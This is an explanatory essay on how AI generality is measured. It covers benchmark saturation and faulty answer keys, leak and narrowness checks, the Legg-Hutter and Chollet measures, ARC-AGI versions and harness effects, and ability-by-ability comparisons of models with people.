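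Wrong answer keys work differently, because they lower the score a perfect model can reach. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 90%. If five perfect models all scored 90%, anyone who assumed that a perfect model would score 100% would conclude that the benchmark had stagnated and that the models still had something to learn.

Something like this seems to have happened with FrontierMath. Epoch AI first estimated, from a sample of second reviews, that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. By October 2025, models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI assumed an error rate of 10%, which it considered cautious, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time. Epoch later checked the benchmark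 with help from AI, and in May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If all those flags were right, a flawless mathematician could have scored only about 67%.

The corrected version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12. Many problems that had seemed too hard for AI may have been faulty. Shortly before the correction, Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* gave a best score of 50% and reported that Epoch expected the benchmark to saturate in the next year or two. Within a few months, a model had reached 88% on Tier 4. Better models and better questions both contributed, but the two scores come from different models, so they alone cannot show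 how much of the increase came from each.

Many benchmarks with open-ended answers use another AI model as a judge, and these judges make mistakes too. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026) compared two such judges on mathematics problems, with people checking cases where they disagreed. One judge, Omni-Judge, was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements on sound questions. Changing the judge altered both the scores and the ranking of the models, and the judges disagreed more often on harder problems. A benchmark can therefore stop ranking the best models correctly well before they have mastered the task, because the judge can no longer grade their answers reliably.

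### Solved, leaked or narrow

A score near the ceiling may mean that models have solved the task, that they had already seen the answers, or that the test covered too little to be hard. More than one of these can be true at once. Researchers can often tell which apply, but only with evidence beyond the score.

The most direct check for a leak is to compare a model's scores on questions its developer could have seen with its scores on similar questions the developer could not have seen. FrontierMath allows this because OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to part of it. When GPT-5.2 Pro set a record on the original Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI had kept back the other 20. Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%). If training on the available problems had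 produced the record, the model should have scored higher on the 28. This is good evidence against a leak in that case, although the problems Epoch kept back may have been easier, and the result is not direct evidence about later models. Scale Labs, which helped create Humanity's Last Exam, keeps a private set of questions for the same kind of check.

If a benchmark has no held-back questions, researchers can test for memorisation by rewording the public ones, changing the numbers, or removing part of a question and checking whether the model can supply it. A model that understands a question should cope with new wording, but should not be able to guess the exact missing text. Researchers can also use errors in the answer key. If 5% of the keyed answers are wrong in ways that a competent person would be unlikely to reproduce, a model that scores 99% must be giving many of those wrong answers,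 which suggests that it memorised them.

None of these checks would reveal that a test is narrow, because a narrow test can still be clean. One sign of a narrow test is that weak models do well on it. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) ran 41 freely downloadable models on several tests of whether a system can tell what a user wants. On SNIPS, where the system sorts smart-home requests into seven types, 32 of the 41 scored above 80%. BLOOM-7B, one of the worst models overall, scored 91.4%. On Powerplay11, a harder test of supposedly the same ability, the best model scored only 53.7%, so SNIPS alone would have overstated how well the models understand users' requests.

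Narrowness is harder to spot when only strong models score well, as on GPQA, so researchers have to look for tasks that call for the same ability in another form. Epoch's staff tried this informally by laying out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, giving models the instruction manual, and asking at which step each part first appeared. The best models scored around 40% in spring 2026, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. The result shows that a model can be excellent at graduate-level questions in text and still poor at a practical puzzle that combines reading with looking at objects, though it doesn't show that GPQA is a bad test of science.

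The same Epoch newsletter mentions that some models suggested walking when asked how to get to a nearby car wash to have a car cleaned. Such mistakes are memorable but weak evidence of a general gap. People fall for trick questions too, and according to the newsletter, such failures seemed to be getting harder to find.

A high average score can hide a gap in the skills a benchmark tests. A model that scores 97% overall could have failed every question on a topic that makes up 3% of the test. Akhtar and colleagues therefore recommend publishing separate scores for different skills, with the uncertainty in each. A hospital choosing a model to check drug doses should care far more about its score on the few dosing questions than about its total.

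If models still score high when the questions are new, the answer keys are corrected, the format is changed and the results are broken down by skill, the best explanation is that they have mastered the task. Saturation is then good news about the models, as Akhtar and colleagues say. They worry more about benchmarks with known faults. Akhtar and Reuel call saturation on a faulty benchmark the worst case, because it makes people falsely confident that they know what a model can do.

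Mastering a single benchmark, however hard, does not by itself show generality. Scale Labs writes that high accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not alone suggest that a model can do research independently or is an AGI. Similarly, a mathematician who solved every Tier 4 problem would show great mathematical ability, but not that she could manage a building site.

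Many saturated benchmarks together are better evidence of generality than one, but not in proportion to their number, because so many of them have the same form. Epoch describes the traditional recipe as text tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can finish in a few hours. MMLU, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath all fit this description fairly closely. A system could score 100% on all four without having to keep a project going for a month, learn a colleague's preferences or notice that a client had asked for the wrong thing, and a fifth benchmark of the same form would not test those abilities either.

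## Measuring how well a system learns something new

A model can get the same score on a chemistry exam because it learns chemistry easily or because its developers trained it on an enormous amount of chemistry. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure learning directly, by giving a system tasks that are new to it and recording how well it learns to do them and how much practice it needs.

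### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the broadest measure of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine an agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program, dealing with an environment in turns. On each turn the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's intelligence is a sum over environments:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> × *V*<sub>μ</sub>(π)

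- π is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is a single environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
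- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score.

The agent starts without knowing which environment it is in, so it has to work out the rules from what it observes. The sooner it does, the more reward it can collect. The weight of an environment, 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup>, halves with each extra bit of complexity, so the simplest environments count most.

The choice of weights can change which system scores higher. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 3 and 5 bits and weights of 0.5, 0.125 and about 0.031. A specialist that collects the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others scores 0.50. A generalist that collects 0.6 in all three scores 0.6 times the total weight of 0.656, or about 0.39. It would have to collect about 0.76 in each environment to match the specialist. If each environment had a weight of one third, the generalist would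 score 0.60 and the specialist 0.33.

Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because the weights have to shrink for an infinite sum to stay finite, and because trying simple explanations first is usually a sensible way to learn. But complexity depends on the programming language. In a language where the specialist's environment took 4 bits instead of 1, the specialist would score about 0.06 and the generalist about 0.13. Changing the language alters *K* by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be large compared with the lengths of the short programs that receive most of the weight. For this reason, Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that the measure is subjective.

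Nobody can compute the measure exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, and there is no general way to find *K*. Proving that a program is the shortest one for its environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which of them will ever finish. Universal intelligence is still a useful definition, but anyone who wants a practical test has to pick a limited set of tasks and decide how much each one counts, and those choices can determine which system scores highest.

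### Skill and learning efficiency

Legg and Hutter's measure also doesn't account for an agent's experience before the test. Two agents that collect the same rewards get the same score, even if one had a thousand years of practice. François Chollet thought this left out an essential part of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished skill, which is how well a system does a task, from the efficiency with which it acquires skills. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a particular task by writing rules for that task or supplying more training examples.

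Chollet's measure therefore compares how far a system had to generalise with its priors (what it knew at the start) and its experience (what it has learned from practice). The result is averaged over a range of tasks. Suppose two people reach the same standard in Finnish, one after 300 hours of lessons and the other after 3,000. They have the same skill, but the first learned more efficiently. If she grew up speaking Estonian, a closely related language, her priors explain part of the difference, and Chollet would give her less credit.

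This is one of the main disagreements in the dispute over AGI. Chollet would agree with Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues that a slow learner can end up playing chess as well as a fast one, but would say the fast learner showed more intelligence in learning the game.

Chollet defined his quantities in terms of program length too, so nobody can calculate his measure exactly either. But he built a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. He tried to keep priors and experience roughly equal for everyone who took it, so that differences in score would reflect differences in learning.

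### The grid puzzles

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and the rules depend only on "core knowledge" that nearly everyone has, such as the idea of an object and basic geometry. The score is the percentage of puzzles for which the solver produces exactly the right grid.

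The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, explains the design in its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Every puzzle is different, so memorising old ones should not help, and each gives too few examples for a system to find the rule by statistics alone. The design worked for about five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Ordinary language models did badly even as they grew larger. Scores rose sharply only in late 2024, with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

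People do well on these puzzles, but their scores depend on who is tested. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the private puzzles, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every one. A LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, cites an independent study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

A system can also do fairly well on the puzzles without any breadth. ARC Prize (2025) describes CompressARC, a tiny neural network with 76,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It starts from random values and learns each puzzle only from that puzzle's examples, which takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. CompressARC learns from very little experience, which is what Chollet wanted to measure, but it can only do grid puzzles.

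ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format but combined several rules in each puzzle, which made it harder to find the answer by trying simple operations. An average puzzle took people about 300 seconds, up from 30. More than 400 untrained people helped test the puzzles, and the foundation kept only the puzzles that at least two of them had solved. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the average score for typical people as 60%.

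The new version was saturated sooner than the first. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December 2025, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026. Scores also rose in the foundation's yearly competition, in which teams publish their methods and their systems run offline. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

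The foundation thinks some of this progress came from a new kind of overfitting. A developer can have a model invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the private puzzles are no longer very new to the model, even though it has never seen them. The foundation's evidence is a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the correct ARC number codes for green and magenta although nothing in the prompt mentioned ARC or its colours. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much the training raised its score. The foundation admits it doesn't know this, or whether developers did it on purpose.

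*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a different problem, which is that many real tasks are unlike ARC puzzles. Every ARC puzzle has a single right answer, and the solver finds it by looking for the simplest rule that fits the examples. But a manager who has to improve a failing shop must first decide what counts as an improvement, and she can't learn that from worked examples.

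### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, partly addresses that criticism. It replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and how to win as part of the test. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

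Most of the other changes make it harder to prepare for the test or to win by luck. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and the foundation made the private ones harder and deliberately different. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys. To check that two games differ, the designers ask whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This check applies the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity. The foundation also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. It had learned from a 2025 trial, described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*, that a few early games could be won by trying moves without any reasoning.

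The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because an action is a unit of experience with the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the rule:

1. For each level, divide the human baseline (the median number of actions among the people who completed that level) by the number the AI used, and square the result. An AI that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The maximum is 115%, and an unfinished level scores 0.
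2. Average the levels of each game, counting level 1 once, level 2 twice and so on. The result cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI finished. An AI that finishes four levels out of five can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%.
3. Average the games.

Only moves in the game count as actions. An AI isn't penalized for reasoning between moves, however long it takes, so the score measures how much experience it needs rather than how much computation.

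### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave these results at launch: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two numbers measure different things. The 0.26% is a score under the rule above, while the 100% means that at least two people had finished every game.

About ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco. They had no instructions. They earned roughly $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person tried about nine games on average, so no one came close to playing all of them.

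ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. Everyone who tried one of the games finished it, but only two out of 14 people finished the game that was hardest for people. Altogether, testers finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%. The average would probably be lower on the private games, which are harder.

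The 100% therefore shows that some untrained people can finish each game, which rules out unfair games as the reason a model failed. But an ordinary person would not score 100%. The 48% probably understates what people can do when they try hard, because half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes and a tester lost only $5 by giving up.

The baseline is also demanding because it leaves out people who never finished the level. If only two of ten people finish a game, those two set the standard for its last level. The baseline was even stricter at launch, when it used the second-best player. In April the foundation switched to the median, because one lucky early choice could otherwise decide a level's baseline. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

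### From 0.26% to 100%

The 0.26% was GPT-5.4's score. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview higher, at 0.37%, but no leading model reached 1%. Eight months later GPT-6.2 scored 100%. The table gives the main steps, with scores on games the foundation keeps private. It separates results from the two harnesses the foundation now uses.

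| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The foundation's public score table, ARC Prize's *Results*, doesn't list the harness used for each score. Faisal identifies the harness for the last three models' scores, except for Fable's higher score. That score probably came from the Provider Adapter, because it is well above the 81.2% he reports for the standard harness. Two other high scores in the table, 96.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon, may also have come from the adapter, but neither source confirms this.

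Comparing scores from different harnesses can be badly misleading. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage, like that of many others, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in this way. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement for two months.

### What the two harnesses change

The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning that a model writes before each move, while the standard harness keeps only the model's visible reply, where it can leave itself notes. In the version OpenAI examined in July, the standard harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter instead has the model summarise the earlier part, which developers call compaction.

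OpenAI first argued for this in July, when it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could finish Pokémon FireRed but did badly on much smaller games. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to about a sixth. OpenAI's explanation is that Sol had been working out each game afresh on every turn. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that it uses one standard approach, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair.

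By September the foundation had decided to publish both kinds of score. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, scores with the standard harness show how models from different companies compare when they all have the same minimal interface and must decide for themselves what to write down. Scores with the Provider Adapter show how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The foundation adds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness too.

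The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember what they had just been thinking. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move and had only her notes would probably do much worse, and we would not conclude that she was bad at learning. The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, since otherwise a model might win because its maker has better memory software.

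Astra's score depended on the model's ability to learn as well as on the harness, though TNW's headline attributed it to the harness alone. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. With reasoning off there should be little private reasoning to save, so the way the adapter keeps the record of play probably matters a great deal too. The harness lets a model use what it has learned, but GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help in July and scored only 38.3%, on easier games.

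A harness can also contain a solution worked out by someone other than the model, which would be a much better reason to dismiss a score. Before launch, the foundation found a clear case in a harness that researchers at Duke University built while looking at three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The Provider Adapter is different because OpenAI offers the same features to any developer for any task, and they helped across the whole set of private games.

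### Fewer moves than people

In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected AI to keep using more actions than people even after it could finish the games, because it thought models would need to explore much more. Instead, leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as a person.

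Astra's notes suggest that it was working out the rules as it played. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, with symbols for objects, positions and planned moves. In a separate experiment, the foundation let it write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols. The people tested had no such tools, so the foundation doesn't compare the results of that experiment with theirs.

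Astra was efficient in the number of actions it needed, but not in cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. This gap may not last, because prices for the same performance tend to fall quickly.

The larger doubt is that ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions taken in the game itself, whereas Chollet's measure counts all the practice a system has had. ARC-AGI-3 relies on the games being new to everyone. Many people have played video games for years, but a developer could train a model on millions of artificial games in the same style. The model would then need few actions because the games resembled ones it had practised, much as an Estonian speaker needs few Finnish lessons because the languages are similar.

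There is some evidence of this for an earlier model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by the researcher Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on this type of game, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning, since a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty at all. His objection is reasonable, and two games are too few to settle the question.

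The 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition gives a clearer sign of what special preparation can do. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.6% with a system that runs offline. Teams build these systems specifically to play ARC-AGI-3 games, and many general-purpose models not built for the games do far worse. A high score is therefore better evidence of general learning when the system was not prepared for the test, and outsiders cannot check whether Astra was.

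### Where the test still separates models

The best models have saturated ARC-AGI-3 in the adapter, where several score above 97%. But we can still learn a lot about other models from the benchmark. In the foundation's table, nine entries since July score below 10%, including six from September or later.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
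| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Muse Spark Open | October | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the grid puzzles, but one scores nearly 30 times as much as the other on the games. The older scores alone would suggest that the two models handle new problems about equally well. The table doesn't list the harness used for each model, so a difference in harnesses may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

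The standard harness also separates the leading models, with Claude Fable 5.2 about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In July, before any of these scores, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that the low results on ARC-AGI-3 would disappear once models had better memory. This is more or less what happened for the best models with the adapter, but they still score much lower without it.

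### Whether it makes Astra an AGI

The foundation follows Chollet in defining AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's results a major milestone, but not proof of AGI. It notes that the games are closed and rule-bound, and that it said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, so it is not changing its standard now. TNW reports that Mike Knoop, another co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

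Someone who thinks AGI has arrived could reply that the foundation used the same test as evidence against AGI when AI was doing badly. When it published its human data in April, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Five months later, Astra was using fewer actions than most people who finished the levels. If the gap proved that AGI did not exist, closing it should be at least some evidence that it now does. OpenAI based its talk of an AGI era partly on this score.

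Success at one kind of game is some evidence that a system is an AGI, but it does not show that the system could learn every other skill. On the foundation's definition, a single skill that people can easily learn and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI. The foundation was therefore entitled to treat failure as decisive and success as encouraging. However, no finite number of tests can establish that a system can learn "any skill", so under this definition a sceptic has reason to keep asking for more tests.

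In 2024, Chollet proposed a more practical criterion, that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. This keeps the standard fixed while letting the tests change. If a determined group of designers tried for a year to find such tasks and could not, that would be strong evidence for AGI. Designers have not reached that point. In the summer of 2026, AI agents were still struggling to run a small shop or organise a wedding, which many ordinary people can do.

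The foundation says it is looking at ways to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself or its successors better. According to Faisal, it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. The first three versions were informative about AGI because untrained people could do the tasks. Most people rarely come up with an idea that nobody has had before, so the foundation will have to find forms of invention that ordinary testers can manage in an afternoon. If its testers fail too, a low score on ARC-AGI-4 would not show that AI falls short of human level.

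## Comparing a system with people, ability by ability

A system could win every game in ARC-AGI-3 and still forget what its user told it the day before. To find such gaps, some researchers test many abilities separately and compare the system with people on each, which produces a profile of its strengths and weaknesses.

### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as deep as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus. The standard is what one educated person can do, not the combined knowledge of all educated people. The definition leaves out economic value because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

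Hendrycks and colleagues chose the abilities with the help of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by studying how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the definition with a list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of the definition's 33 authors. Hendrycks's group dropped six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, and formed ten from the rest.

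Each of the ten is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 is an AGI. The table shows how the authors scored two OpenAI models.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
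| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person you met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out a shape after someone has rotated it | 0 | 4 |
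| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is made up of narrower ones, which share its points. In reasoning, for example, induction (finding the rule behind some examples) is worth 4 points. Deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) are worth 2 each, and planning and adapting to feedback are worth 1 each. GPT-5 scored 7 because it earned half the points for induction, none for adapting to feedback, and full marks for the rest.

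The definition describes tasks and gives examples rather than fixing a set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it flexible, but two graders could reach different totals. The paper accepts this and says that readers can judge whether a grader was reasonable.

### The zero for memory

Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories. In these tasks, a user might ask how the novel draft she shared yesterday ended, or request a balance sheet in a format she explained earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues liken the result to amnesia because the model must relearn the context in every interaction. The blog post *Continual Learning* gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week.

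How much the zero score matters to the dispute over AGI depends on the definition. A person with severe amnesia may still talk sensibly and solve hard problems. Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues would have no reason to deny that she has general intelligence, but she would struggle to keep most jobs. The zero is a much more serious problem for anyone who says that a model meets the definition in OpenAI's charter or Mark Gubrud's original one, because both are about replacing people at work. It also supports Ben Goertzel's complaint that models cannot learn on the job.

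The scores date from 2025. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model* was still using the published scores in November. Newer models would probably do better. GPT-6 Astra is very good at ARC-AGI-3, which requires players to work out unstated rules from feedback, a task close to the one on which GPT-5 scored zero. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 post on One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick judges Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still finds areas where the model is well behind people, but thinks the gaps no longer consist of simple errors or invented facts. This is one user's impression, but it suggests that GPT-5's score of 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts may also be out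 of date as a guide to newer models.

Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, estimates a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that most of the remaining gaps call for ordinary research and engineering. A score of 95% would not guarantee a complete set of abilities, because a system could reach it with only half the points for memory storage.

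### Averages that hide a gap

A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on memory storage would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this total would be misleading, and recommend publishing the score for each ability with it. They also compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. That comparison fits badly with their scoring, since adding up points lets a high score on one ability make up for a failure on another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes the same objection to the equal weights, and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent.

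Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different way of averaging. If the scores on *n* abilities are *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, their generalised mean is

*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

The number *p* controls how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the result is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

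Suppose one system scores 50% on all ten abilities, while another scores 100% on five and 0% on the other five. Both have an arithmetic mean of 50%. When *p* is 0.5, we average the square roots of the scores and square the result. The second system's square roots are 10 and 0, which average 5, so its overall score is 25%. Its geometric mean is zero because the product of its scores is zero. The first system scores 50% whatever the value of *p*.

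Fourati averages the result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 and calls this average the coherence score. The table compares the two invented systems with his results for the real models.

| System | Arithmetic mean | *p* = 0.5 | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten abilities at 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Five at 100%, five at 0% | 50% | 25% | 0% | about 12% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 7% |
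| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 24% |

GPT-5's arithmetic mean is one point above the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues now give. Its zero on memory storage would make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with a millionth of full marks. The resulting 16% depends entirely on that choice. A thousandth would give about 31%, and a billionth about 8%. The coherence score is much less sensitive to the replacement value and would still be about 22% with true zeros.

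The strict means are very sensitive to small improvements in the weakest ability. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its arithmetic mean rises by only three points, to 61%, while its geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. Such a large increase is reasonable if memory was holding back everything else, but that is an assumption built into the formula, which would give the same increase for a missing ability that hardly mattered.

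A deaf adult with full marks on the other nine abilities would have an arithmetic mean of 90% and a true geometric mean of zero, yet nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Fourati acknowledges that no single number can capture general intelligence, and recommends reporting the arithmetic mean and the coherence score together.

As an outside check, he points out that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% to 18% depending on the version, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect the percentage of puzzles a system solves to match its average over ten abilities. The winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored above 90%, but that score doesn't measure how well the system hears or remembers.

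### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that earlier tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, cover too little of human cognition and lack good comparisons with people. Their own framework, from March 2026, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception, which includes reading text as well as seeing and hearing
- generation, the production of text, speech and actions
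- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its control over it
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habitual response

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Only four of the ten names closely match those of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities, although the tasks overlap more than the names do.

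The proposed protocol has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and isolate one faculty as far as possible. An independent third party should check the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the evaluators work out what percentage of the people the system beats on each faculty, along with the uncertainty in each figure. Some of that uncertainty arises because a model can give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

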